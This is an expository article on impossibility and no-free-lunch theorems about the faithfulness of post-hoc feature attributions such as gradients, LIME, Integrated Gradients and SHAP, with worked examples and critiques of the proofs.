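# Impossibility and no-free-lunch results for faithful post-hoc explanations of machine-learning models

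## What post-hoc explanations are and what it means for one to be faithful

A post-hoc explanation is a description of how a trained machine-learning model behaves, made after training and kept separate from the model. People want such descriptions because many models that help decide on loans, diagnoses or job interviews, such as deep neural networks and large forests of decision trees, are too complex for a person to read. A common form is a short list of the model's input features (income, age, body temperature), each with a number for how important it was to a single prediction.

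Since 2019, researchers have proved several theorems about the limits of post-hoc explanations. Some show that certain desirable properties cannot all hold together. Others show that explanations of a given kind cannot be faithful, meaning true to what the model does, for every model in a rich class. How worrying these results are depends on what "faithful" means, and each theorem gives its own precise definition.

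In the theorems, a trained model is a function $f$ that takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ with $d$ features and returns a number $f(x)$, such as a price or the probability that a borrower defaults. How the model was trained doesn't matter, but the *model class* does. This is the set of functions that $f$ must belong to, given what people know before they explain it (that it is linear, say, or a decision tree of limited depth). A *feature attribution* is a vector of $d$ scores, one per feature, for the prediction at a particular $x$. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, write it as $\Phi(f, \mu, x)$, where $\mu$ is a *baseline*, a reference input or distribution of reference inputs against which some methods measure the prediction. People who blame a cause for an outcome compare the outcome with what would have happened without the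 cause. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the baseline to represent that absence, and suggest an all-black image as the baseline for pictures.

### Four ways to score a feature

The product $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(2, 1)$, where it equals 2, shows how four popular methods work and where they differ.

The simplest score is the gradient, which *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) put forward as an explanation for classifiers:

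$$\nabla f(x) = \left( \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_d} \right).$$

The gradient measures how fast the output changes when one feature moves by a tiny amount. For the product $x_1x_2$, the gradient is $(x_2, x_1)$, so the scores at $(2, 1)$ are $(1, 2)$. One drawback is that the gradient is zero wherever the function is flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the output is 1 there and 0 at an input of 0.

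LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. The procedure switches random subsets of the features off, records what $f$ returns each time, and fits a simple model $g$, usually a linear one with few non-zero weights, to the results:

$$\min_{g \in G} \; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

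Here $z'$ records which features are on in the sample $z$, $D$ is a distance, and $\Omega$ penalises a complicated $g$. Samples closer to $x$ get more weight, and the width $\sigma$ sets how quickly that weight falls with distance. The coefficients of $g$ are the scores, and each measures roughly how much a feature's presence adds to the output among samples near $x$. For the product, suppose "off" means zero, $D^2$ counts the features switched off, and there is no penalty. A linear fit with a constant term over the four on/off patterns then gives both features the same score, $2/(1 + e^{-1/\sigma^2})$. The user picks $\sigma$, and each score is close to 2 when $\sigma$ is narrow and close to 1 when it is wide.

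To get round the flat spots, Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradient along the straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)\, d\alpha.$$

The score measures how much of the total change along that line comes from moving feature $i$. With zero as the baseline, the line runs through the points $(2\alpha, \alpha)$. The scores are $2\int_0^1 \alpha\, d\alpha = 1$ for $x_1$ and $\int_0^1 2\alpha\, d\alpha = 1$ for $x_2$, so the explanation is $(1, 1)$.

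SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Let $v(S)$ be the average output when the features in the set $S$ keep their values from $x$ and the remaining features vary. Then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr).$$

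The score is the average change in the expected output when the value of feature $i$ becomes known, taken over every order in which the features could become known. If the features are independent with mean zero, knowing only one factor of the product leaves the expected output at 0, and knowing both brings it to 2. Each feature therefore gets half of the 2, so the scores are again $(1, 1)$.

To compute $v(S)$, one can let the remaining features vary as they do among inputs that share the known values (the conditional average) or as they do in the whole population (the marginal average). The two averages are equal when the features are independent, but otherwise they can differ a good deal. For example, if $f(x) = x_1$ and $x_2$ is always an exact copy of $x_1$, using the conditional average splits the credit evenly between $x_1$ and $x_2$, although $f$ does not depend on $x_2$.

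Integrated Gradients and SHAP both obey a rule called *completeness*, or efficiency in the case of Shapley values:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{d} \Phi(f, \mu, x)_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}[f(X)].$$

The scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the baseline. For the product, that difference is 2, and $1 + 1 = 2$. The gradient's scores add up to 3, which has no particular meaning. Completeness fixes only the total, so the two methods can divide it differently. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$ with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives $(1, 0)$ and the Shapley value gives $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. Sundararajan and colleagues, who supply the example, think preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

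### Which answer is faithful?

For the product at $(2, 1)$ there are now two main candidates, the gradient $(1, 2)$ and $(1, 1)$. If $x_2$ rises from 1 to 1.1, the output rises by 0.2, which matches the gradient's score of 2. A person who reads $(1, 1)$ as a pair of slopes expects a rise of only 0.1. If both features are set to zero, the output falls by 2, which is the sum of the scores in $(1, 1)$, whereas the gradient's slopes predict a fall of 4. If only $x_1$ is set to zero, the output also falls by 2. The gradient's slopes predict this correctly, but a person who reads the score of 1 in $(1, 1)$ as the effect of removing $x_1$ expects a fall of only 1.

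The arithmetic is correct, but the scores depend on what the input is compared with. Similarly, we can't say how much of a rectangle's area is due to its height until we choose something to compare the rectangle with. Integrated Gradients gives the product scores of $(0, 2)$ from the baseline $(2, 0)$ and $(3, -1)$ from the baseline $(0, 2)$. The negative score goes to a feature whose increase would raise the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) works through the same function at $(1, 1)$ and treats the conflicting scores as valid answers to different comparisons.

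A theorem about unfaithful explanations therefore has to fix a sense of the word first, and the theorems use four.

One sense of faithfulness is closeness to $f$ over a *neighbourhood*, the inputs around $x$ that the explanation should cover. The LIME paper asks for explanations that are "locally faithful" and grants that complete faithfulness is often impossible short of a complete description of the model. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) generalises this idea by treating an explanation as a simple function $g$ that minimises the expected loss $\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\,\ell(f, g, x, \xi)$, where $\mathcal{Z}$ is a distribution of perturbations $\xi$ around $x$. It shows that many popular methods approximate $f$ locally in this way. In the running example, the plane that the gradient defines at $(2, 1)$ differs from the product by exactly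 $(x_1 - 2)(x_2 - 1)$. This error is at most 0.01 while neither feature moves by more than 0.1, but it reaches 2 at the origin.

Bilodeau and colleagues focus instead on *counterfactual model behaviour*, meaning how the prediction would change if one feature of the input changed. A user might ask whether a higher credit score would raise this applicant's chance of a loan, or whether the watermark on the X-ray affects the diagnosis. An explanation is faithful in this sense if the user can answer such questions from the scores alone. The scores $(3, -1)$ mislead anyone who takes the sign as the direction of the effect, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for rich model classes, users of a whole family of methods can do no better than guessing. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which studies the explanations that language models give of their own answers, applies a related test,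 in which an explanation is faithful if observers who have it predict the model's output on related inputs better than observers who do not.

A third group of results defines faithfulness using logic. For a classifier, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, call a set of features an *abductive explanation* if their values guarantee the prediction whatever the other features' values are, and removing any feature from the set would lose that guarantee. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and scores are faithful if they agree with relevance. Suppose a rule approves a loan if the applicant has a high salary or a guarantor, and an applicant has a high salary but no guarantor. The salary alone guarantees approval, so the guarantor feature is irrelevant. Yet if all four combinations of the two features are equally likely, the Shapley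 values are $\tfrac38$ for the salary and $-\tfrac18$ for the missing guarantor.

Marques-Silva and Huang argue that an irrelevant feature can even outrank a relevant one. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) also reports relevant features with a Shapley value of exactly zero, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the misranking can occur for boolean functions with any number of variables. These results concern exact Shapley values, so approximating them better would not fix the problem. It is less clear whether the results discredit Shapley values. The $-\tfrac18$ in the loan example reflects something true, because for a person who does not yet know the salary, learning that there is no guarantor lowers the chance of approval from $\tfrac34$ to $\tfrac12$. The number is misleading only when someone uses it to answer the logical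 question.

The last sense concerns what the reader learns. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, start with the functions in the model class that agree with $f$ at $x$, then keep only those that would also have received the same explanation. A useful explanation must make this second set substantially smaller than the first. They add this requirement because ordinary faithfulness allows an explanation that is true but gives the reader no new information.

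How much an explanation reveals about a function depends on what the reader already knows. Suppose $f$ is the product $x_1 x_2$, and the reader knows that $f = a x_1 + b x_2 + c x_1 x_2$ but not the three coefficients. The prediction at $(2, 1)$ gives one equation. The gradient $(1, 2)$ gives two more, and together they force $a = b = 0$ and $c = 1$. The Integrated Gradients scores $(1, 1)$ add only one new equation to the prediction, because by completeness their sum equals the prediction, so $f = x_1/2 + x_2$ remains possible. If the reader knows only that $f$ is differentiable, even the gradient and the prediction together do not determine the function, because adding $1000(x_1 - 2)^2$ to the product changes neither of them at $(2, 1)$.

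### Faithful and plausible

In all four senses, faithfulness is separate from how convincing an explanation sounds. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call the latter plausibility. They worry about a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that does not reflect how the model reached it. They also warn against inferring faithfulness from helpfulness. For example, a system might highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust predictions that came with highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight misstated what the model relied on. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) repeats the warning for language models, whose fluent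 explanations can hide a reliance on spurious patterns.

Faithfulness to the model is also different from truth about the world. If a network diagnoses patients by a hospital's watermark, a faithful explanation points to the watermark. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that a faithful explanation shows what a scientific model relies on but does not establish whether nature works the same way.

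The theorems use a weaker notion of faithfulness than the everyday one in one respect. Jacovi and Goldberg define a faithful explanation as one that reflects the model's reasoning process. The theorems mostly treat $f$ as a map from inputs to outputs, so two networks with different internal workings and identical outputs count as the same model. This strengthens the negative results, because an explanation that cannot capture how outputs depend on inputs is unlikely to do better on the steps in between. There is still no agreed definition of faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds many working definitions, and a single explanation can meet one but fail another.

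### What an impossibility theorem has to show

The typical theorem has the form "for every method of a certain kind, there is a model in a certain class for which the explanation fails in a certain sense". Each part can be broad or narrow. The methods may be a single algorithm or everything that obeys completeness and one or two further rules. The models may be all differentiable functions or only shallow decision trees. The wider the class, the easier the theorem is to prove and the less we can conclude from it about any particular network in use. "There is a model" is a much weaker statement than "for most models", since one model on which a method fails refutes only the claim that the method always works. A statement about most models requires a probability distribution over models and a justification for choosing it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove their main theorem in the worst-case form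 and add an average-case result for a small family of polynomials.

Some of this is too obvious to be interesting. Two numbers cannot determine a function on the plane, so it takes no theorem to expect that different models will sometimes get the same scores. For example, $x_1 x_2$ and $x_1/2 + x_2$ have the same output at $(2, 1)$, and both Integrated Gradients and SHAP give them the same scores of $(1, 1)$ there. Jacovi and Goldberg object to all such counterexamples for this reason. They argue that an explanation approximates the model and so loses information, which means it must deviate from the model on some inputs. They regard strict faithfulness as a "unicorn" and would rather measure degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks or regions of the input space.

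The objection is strong against a theorem that shows only that information is lost. It is much weaker if the user wanted the lost information. Both models in the pair above increase with both features, so a person who asks only which way the output moves can confuse them and still get the right answer. Confusing them can mislead a person who asks how fast the output grows with $x_2$, because the rate is 2 for one model and 1 for the other. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that shared attributions are unavoidable. They also prove that, for any two candidate behaviours a user may want to tell apart, a rich enough class contains models that differ in exactly that way and still receive the same score. Such a result matters when it covers every method in a broad family and when an ordinary network could represent the models that share a score.

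Several of these results are called "no free lunch", a name from learning theory. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the original idea with a learner who guesses each morning, from the previous days alone, whether the oatmeal will be tasty. Three days allow 8 histories and 128 possible rules for guessing. Every rule is always right in exactly one history, always wrong in exactly one, wrong once in three and wrong twice in three, so averaged over the histories it is wrong half the time. David Wolpert's theorems of the 1990s generalise this by showing that if all problems are equally likely, all learning algorithms do equally well on cases they have not seen. Critics object that nothing can be learned in such a world, and Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, agrees that the theorems are not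 a reason to assume this. In another version, which Belot (2020) calls absolute in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, every learner fails on some task where another learner succeeds, with no averaging over tasks. The theorems about explanations mostly resemble this absolute version, and Han and colleagues use the name "no free lunch" for a result in which neighbourhoods take the place of learning tasks.

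## No explanation fits every neighbourhood

Han and colleagues treat eight popular explanation methods as local approximations of the model. Each method fits a simple function to the model, but their scores differ because they fit it over different inputs or measure the fit differently. Putting the methods in this common form makes it easy to prove that no simple function fits a complicated model everywhere.

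### Eight methods as one fitting problem

Let $x_0$ be the input whose prediction needs explaining. The user picks a class $G$ of simple functions, a distribution $\mathcal{Z}$ of random perturbations $\xi$, a rule for combining $\xi$ with $x_0$, and a loss $\ell$ that measures how far $f$ and a simple function $g$ differ at the perturbed input. As before, the explanation minimises the average loss:

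$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\, \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi).$$

Han and colleagues call this *local function approximation*. They require $f$ and $g$ to take the same inputs, and the average loss to be zero exactly when $f$ and $g$ agree on every perturbed input.

In all eight methods $g$ is linear, $g(x) = w^\top x$, and the weights $w$ are the scores. The loss is either the squared difference between outputs or the squared difference between gradients, known as gradient matching. If the user adds noise $\xi$ to $x_0$ and matches gradients, the task is to find the single vector $w$ with the smallest average squared distance to $\nabla f(x_0 + \xi)$. The solution is the average gradient over the noisy copies, which is what SmoothGrad computes. As the noise shrinks to zero, this average becomes the plain gradient at $x_0$.

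If the user instead multiplies $x_0$ by a random number between 0 and 1, the perturbed inputs lie on the line from zero to $x_0$, and the chain rule multiplies each slope by the feature's value. The solution is $x_0$ times the average gradient along that line, which is Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline.

The table also includes four methods not discussed earlier. C-LIME is a version of LIME that adds noise instead of switching features off. Gradient × Input multiplies each feature's slope by its value. KernelSHAP estimates SHAP scores with a weighted linear fit, and Occlusion records how much the output falls when one feature is set to zero. The last column gives the scores for $x_1x_2$ at $(2,1)$, with zero as the "off" value.

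| Method | Perturbed inputs | Loss | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $x_0$ plus Gaussian noise of vanishing width | gradient matching | $(1, 2)$ |
| SmoothGrad | $x_0$ plus Gaussian noise | gradient matching | $(1, 2)$ |
| C-LIME | $x_0$ plus Gaussian noise | squared error | $(1, 2)$ |
| Integrated Gradients | $x_0$ times a number between 0 and 1 | gradient matching | $(1, 1)$ |
| Gradient × Input | $x_0$ times a number just below 1 | gradient matching | $(2, 2)$ |
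| LIME | random features off, more weight near $x_0$ | squared error | from $(1, 1)$ to $(2, 2)$, depending on the width |
| KernelSHAP | random features off, Shapley weights | squared error | $(1, 1)$ |
| Occlusion | one feature off at a time | squared error | $(2, 2)$ |

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the framework to explain why different methods disagree about the same prediction. They hypothesise that methods which trace a prediction to training examples, or to parts of a network, may also be function approximations.

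The eight methods do not fit the definition exactly. Occlusion approximates the fall in the output rather than the output itself. LIME and KernelSHAP apply $g$ to the on/off pattern and $f$ to the actual feature values, although the definition requires both to take the same inputs. KernelSHAP is also only loosely local, since it gives a pattern that keeps only one feature the same weight as a pattern that removes only one. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) defines a local explanation as a region around the input plus a simple classifier for that region. It leaves out Shapley methods because it is unclear which region or classifier they would correspond to.

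Other methods do not fit the framework. For example, DeepLIFT passes scores backwards through a network by modified rules, and it can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem needs a measure of how badly the simple functions in $G$ fall short of $f$. Han and colleagues use

$$d(f, G) = \min_{g \in G} \max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \ell(f, g, 0, x),$$

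where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of all inputs and $\ell(f, g, 0, x)$ is the loss at the input $x$ itself. Each simple function has a worst error somewhere in $\mathcal{X}$, and $d(f,G)$ is the smallest of these worst errors.

**Theorem (no free lunch for explanation methods).** Let $g^*$ be an explanation of $f$ around $x_0$ over a neighbourhood $\mathcal{Z}_1$, with $\max_{\xi_1 \sim \mathcal{Z}_1} \ell(f, g^*, x_0, \xi_1) \le \epsilon$. Then there is another neighbourhood $\mathcal{Z}_2$ with

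$$\max_{\xi_2 \sim \mathcal{Z}_2} \ell(f, g^*, x_0, \xi_2) \ge d(f, G).$$

The proof has four steps:

1. Find the input $x_{\text{adv}}$ at which $g^*$ has its largest loss anywhere in $\mathcal{X}$.
2. Let $\mathcal{Z}_2$ spread the perturbed inputs evenly along the straight line from $x_0$ to $x_{\text{adv}}$.
3. The line includes $x_{\text{adv}}$, so the largest loss on it equals the largest loss of $g^*$ over all of $\mathcal{X}$.
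4. Since $g^*$ belongs to $G$, and $d(f,G)$ is the smallest worst-case loss of any member of $G$, that loss is at least $d(f, G)$.

These steps do not use $\mathcal{Z}_1$ or $\epsilon$. They apply equally to a function picked at random from $G$, because every member of $G$ errs by at least $d(f,G)$ somewhere. So the theorem does not show that a closer fit around $x_0$ forces a worse fit elsewhere.

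Han and colleagues point out that the proof applies to any type of model or input. With binary features, the straight line passes through impossible inputs, but the proof still works if the neighbourhood contains only $x_0$ and $x_{\text{adv}}$.

For example, let $f(x) = x^2$ on $[-1, 1]$, let $G$ be the set of straight lines, and use absolute error as the loss. The gradient explanation at $x_0 = 0.5$ is the tangent $g(x) = x - 0.25$, whose error is $(x - 0.5)^2$. The error is at most 0.01 between 0.4 and 0.6, but it is 2.25 at $x = -1$, where the tangent gives $-1.25$ and the true value is 1.

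The best straight line over the whole range is the flat line at height 0.5, whose error is 0.5 at $-1$, 0 and 1 and smaller everywhere else. Any line with an error below 0.5 at both ends is above 0.5 at both ends, so it is also above 0.5 in the middle. Since $f$ is 0 there, the line's error exceeds 0.5. Hence $d(f, G) = 0.5$. The theorem guarantees that the tangent's error is at least 0.5 somewhere between 0.5 and $-1$, and its maximum error there is much larger.

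In this example, the sign of the explanation depends on the neighbourhood. Around 0.5, the best line has slope 1. Over $[-1, 0.5]$, the neighbourhood from the proof, the line with the smallest maximum error has slope $-0.5$ and is never off by more than about 0.28. Over the whole range, the slope is 0. So the best line can show the output rising with $x$, falling or doing neither, depending on which inputs it is fitted to. I think this is a better reason than the theorem itself to accept Han and colleagues' practical conclusion that looking for the "best" explanation without naming a neighbourhood is futile.

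### What the theorem leaves open

The bound concerns the error at the worst input in $\mathcal{Z}_2$, whereas the methods in the table minimise an average error. The worst error can be much larger than the average. Suppose $f$ is 0 on $[-1, 1]$ except for a spike of height 1 and width 0.002. Every straight line errs by at least 0.5 somewhere, so $d(f,G)$ is again 0.5. Yet the flat line at zero errs by less than 0.001 on average over the interval, and most people would call it a good explanation.

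$d(f,G)$ also depends on which inputs count as possible. For $x^2$, the best straight line has a maximum error of 0.5 on $[-1, 1]$ and 50 on $[-10, 10]$, so counting the wider interval as possible makes $d(f,G)$ larger even if no real input lies outside $[-1, 1]$.

More importantly, the proof picks $\mathcal{Z}_2$ to make $g^*$ look bad. A borrower who could raise their income by a tenth has no use for an explanation that also holds for billionaires, and the theorem is compatible with $g^*$ being excellent over the range that the borrower cares about. (For attributions that obey completeness and linearity, Bilodeau and colleagues prove a failure inside the neighbourhood of interest itself.)

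Some methods can find where an explanation holds. *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations* (2024) describes how to find a box around the input in which $f$ and the simple model differ by at most a chosen $\epsilon$. For the tangent above and $\epsilon = 0.01$, that box is the interval from 0.4 to 0.6. Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, look for the largest cube around the input in which an explanation meets a quality standard with high probability, using only queries to the model.

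The harder problem is how much such a region covers. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg measure this by *local mass*, the probability that a random input from the data falls inside the region. A region that contains only $x_0$ allows a perfect fit, but the explanation then adds nothing to the prediction, while a region that contains every input would make $f$ unnecessary, since people could use $g$ instead. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg find that when there are many features, the regions are often exponentially small in that number, so an explanation can be accurate throughout its neighbourhood and still apply to almost nobody except the person who asked for it.

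Narrow neighbourhoods can also make explanations harder to fit. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) analyses a gradient-based algorithm for finding linear explanations with few features. As the samples concentrate around the input, the algorithm needs more samples and its error guarantee weakens.

### Recovering a model that is already simple

If $f$ belongs to $G$, then $d(f, G) = 0$ and the theorem places no limit on the explanation. Han and colleagues base their positive advice on this case. Lundberg and Lee had already said that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, and Han and colleagues turn a similar idea into a test called *model recovery*. A method passes if, whenever $f$ belongs to $G$, its type of noise can be set so that the fitting problem returns $g^* = f$.

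For $f(x) = 3x_1 - 2x_2$ at $(2, 1)$, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the true weights $(3, -2)$. The other five methods return the weights times the input, $(6, -2)$, so they fail the test. Han and colleagues trace the failure to the loss, which evaluates $g$ at the perturbation $\xi$ instead of at the perturbed input. Correcting this turns Integrated Gradients into a plain average of gradients along the line, which recovers the weights.

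For methods that switch features on and off, the correction is not always enough. If $f(x) = \sin(\pi x)$ and $x_0 = 1$, the output is 0 whether the feature is on or off, so these methods cannot distinguish this function from one that is zero everywhere.

From this Han and colleagues derive advice that depends on the type of input:

- For continuous features, use methods that add noise, or the corrected versions of Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input.
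- For binary features, use LIME, KernelSHAP or Occlusion.
- For discrete features with more than two values, design a new method, because none of the eight perturbs such features properly.

The test is weaker than it looks. On a linear model, a user who knows the input can divide $(6, -2)$ by $(2, 1)$ element by element to recover the weights, so the five methods lose information only about features whose value is zero. Passing the test also provides no evidence about a method's explanations of a deep network, which does not belong to $G$. Han and colleagues describe the test as a sanity check.

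Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, object to judging SHAP by slopes. In their view, a SHAP score is a height, meaning how much a feature's current value contributes to the output, so a test that treats it as a slope is ill-posed. They also prove that a user who has the SHAP scores as functions of the input, and not only at one point, can answer every question about a class of models from them if and only if the models have no feature interactions. The product $x_1x_2$ has an interaction, and correlated features can create others.

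As a practical check, Enouen and Liu suggest training a second model on the same data, built as a sum of one-feature curves. If it is as accurate as the complex model, SHAP is generally trustworthy, but if it is much less accurate, users should be wary of SHAP.

### The experiments

Han and colleagues tested their claims on two datasets. The first, from the World Health Organization, has 2,938 observations of 20 features for 193 countries, which the models used to predict life expectancy. The second has 9,871 applications for home-equity credit with 24 features, which the models used to predict whether the applicant kept up with payments. For each dataset, they trained a regression model (linear for life expectancy, logistic for payments) and three small neural networks with 3, 5 and 8 hidden layers. They then explained predictions for 100 random test inputs.

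The first experiment compared a standard software library's implementations of seven methods with the matching versions of the fitting problem. Each sampling method used 1,000 perturbations. The scores were closest for the matching pairs, as the theory predicts. The methods also formed two clusters, with the gradient and SmoothGrad in one and LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input in the other.

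In the second experiment, both $f$ and $g$ were linear regressions, so the true weights were available for comparison. The gradient and SmoothGrad recovered the weights, and the other five methods recovered the weights times the input. Logistic regression on the credit data gave similar results, and these results mostly confirm the algebra.

The third experiment is the most informative for choosing a method. For each explanation, Han and colleagues changed the lowest-scoring features and measured how much the prediction changed. If an explanation is good, the prediction should change little, because the features it ranks lowest should not matter. The five methods that shrink or remove features did best when the researchers set the features to zero, and the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when they added Gaussian noise. The pattern held on both datasets, across the models, and when they changed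 the highest-scoring features instead. A benchmark that deletes features therefore favours methods that shrink or remove them, regardless of what the user wants to know.

Han and colleagues present this experiment as an illustration of their theorem, but it supports a more useful claim because it compares whole methods on two neighbourhoods that people actually use. The theorem concerns one fixed function and a neighbourhood that an adversary picks. The experiment does not show how large the conflict becomes for complicated models, because its networks were hardly better than linear models. On the credit data, the networks reached a test accuracy of 0.75, against 0.74 for logistic regression. On life expectancy, the linear model's squared error was only about 20% higher than the networks'.

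## Desirable rules for attributions that conflict with one another

Developers often defend an attribution method by listing the rules its scores obey. For example, Integrated Gradients and SHAP obey completeness, and the gradient always matches the model's local slopes. Several researchers have proved that some desirable rules exclude one another, so no method can obey them all. Some of these conflicts matter much more than others.

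### Slopes, totals and a missing intercept

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, study piecewise-linear models. Such a model cuts the input space into regions and uses a single linear function $w_i^\top x + b_i$ throughout each region $\mathcal{U}_i$. Neural networks built from linear layers and ReLU units, which turn a number $z$ into $\max(0, z)$, are of this kind. A *saliency map* $S(x)$ is a feature attribution with $d$ scores. Srinivas and Fleuret want it to have two properties:

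- **Weak dependence on the input.** Within a region, $S(x)$ is the same for every $x$ and depends only on $w_i$ and $b_i$. The model applies one linear rule to the whole region, so the explanation should not vary there either.
- **Completeness.** There is a fixed function $\phi$ such that $\phi(S(x), x) = f(x)$ for every model and every input. This is looser than the completeness of Integrated Gradients and SHAP, because the scores need not add up to anything as long as some recipe recovers the output from them. In a second version, the recipe recovers the change $f(x) - f(x_0)$ from a baseline $x_0$, and may also use $x_0$ and its saliency map.

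The gradient has weak dependence, and Integrated Gradients has completeness. Srinivas and Fleuret argue that no saliency map has both in general.

The proof works by counting parameters. A linear function of $d$ features has $d$ slopes and an intercept. Under weak dependence, the map turns these $d + 1$ numbers into $d$ scores, so two different linear functions must have the same scores. By completeness, $\phi$ then returns the same output for both functions at every input in the region. But two linear functions that agree on a whole region are identical, which is a contradiction.

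The one-feature functions $2t + 1$ and $2t + 5$ both have gradient 2, but at $t = 3$ their outputs are 7 and 11. An attribution $\phi(2, 3)$ that depends only on the gradient and the input is the same for both functions, so it cannot equal both outputs.

This pair creates no conflict when the baseline is in the same region, because subtracting the baseline output removes the intercept and both functions rise by 6 between 0 and 3. Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge this exception. The conflict returns when the baseline is in another region. Suppose one model is 0 up to $t = 0$, then $3t$ up to $t = 1$, then $2t + 1$. A second model is 0 up to $t = 0$, then $7t$ up to $t = 1$, then $2t + 5$. Between $t = -1$ and $t = 3$, the first model's output rises by 7 and the second's by 11, although the two models have the same gradient at each of these points.

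However, counting parameters does not prove the theorem, because a line contains as many points as a plane, so a single number can encode two. For example, interleaving the digits of a slope of 2.34 and an intercept of 5.67 gives the score 25.3647. Minus signs can be encoded in a similar way. The score is constant within each region, and a recipe can separate the digits again and compute the output, so the score satisfies both definitions and the theorem is false as stated.

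Two different linear functions must share a saliency map if the map from functions to scores has to be continuous, so that similar functions get similar scores. With one feature, every linear function is a point in the plane of slopes and intercepts. As a point moves around a circle in that plane, the difference between its score and the score at the opposite point changes sign after half a turn. The difference must therefore be zero somewhere, and there two different functions share a score. The Borsuk–Ulam theorem extends this argument to any number of features. Limited precision also forces different functions to share saliency maps. If every parameter and every score takes up 32 bits, there are $2^{32}$ times as many linear functions as saliency maps.

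The interleaved score would be useless to people anyway, because with an intercept of 5, it jumps from about 15.9 to 25 when the slope rises only from 1.999 to 2.

So the theorem holds for any method that people would want to use, but they usually already have the missing number. A user who sees the slope of 2 and the prediction of 7 at $t = 3$ can work out that the intercept is $7 - 2 \cdot 3 = 1$. In general, the gradient and the prediction together determine the whole linear function in the region. They give no information about other regions, but weak dependence already rules out using such information.

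Srinivas and Fleuret also illustrate a violation of weak dependence with a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both features are at most 1, and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are greater than 1. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives $(2.5, 3.5)$ at $(1.5, 1.5)$, $(4, 4)$ at $(2, 2)$ and $(10, 6)$ at $(4, 4)$. The feature with the larger attribution switches from $x_2$ to $x_1$, although all three points lie in the region where $x_1$ has the larger coefficient.

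Their function is zero everywhere else, so it has jumps that no ReLU network can reproduce. But a continuous function gives the same scores. It is the sum of a curve in $x_1$ with slope 1 up to $x_1 = 1$ and slope 3 afterwards, and a curve in $x_2$ with slope 3 up to $x_2 = 1$ and slope 1 afterwards. At $(1.5, 1.5)$ the $x_2$ curve has risen 3.5 from zero and the $x_1$ curve only 2.5, so the scores are sensible as totals and mislead only a person who reads them as slopes.

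### Adding scores for the bias terms

To get both properties, Srinivas and Fleuret give up the limit of $d$ scores. Each unit in a network adds a constant, its *bias*, to its weighted inputs. For a ReLU network with biases $b$, they prove that

$$f(x; b) = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_j b_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_j}.$$

Doubling the input of a ReLU network without biases doubles its output, and any function that scales in this way equals the first sum alone. The second sum appears once we treat each bias as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1.

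The *full gradient* consists of the slopes $\partial f / \partial x_i$ and the bias scores $b_j \, \partial f / \partial b_j$. It is constant within each region, and together with the input it gives the exact output. The functions $2t + 1$ and $2t + 5$ both have slope 2, but their bias scores are 1 and 5. The full gradient also works where the function is flat and the plain gradient is zero. For $1 - \max(0, 1 - t)$ at $t = 2$, the outer constant gets a score of 1, which is the whole output.

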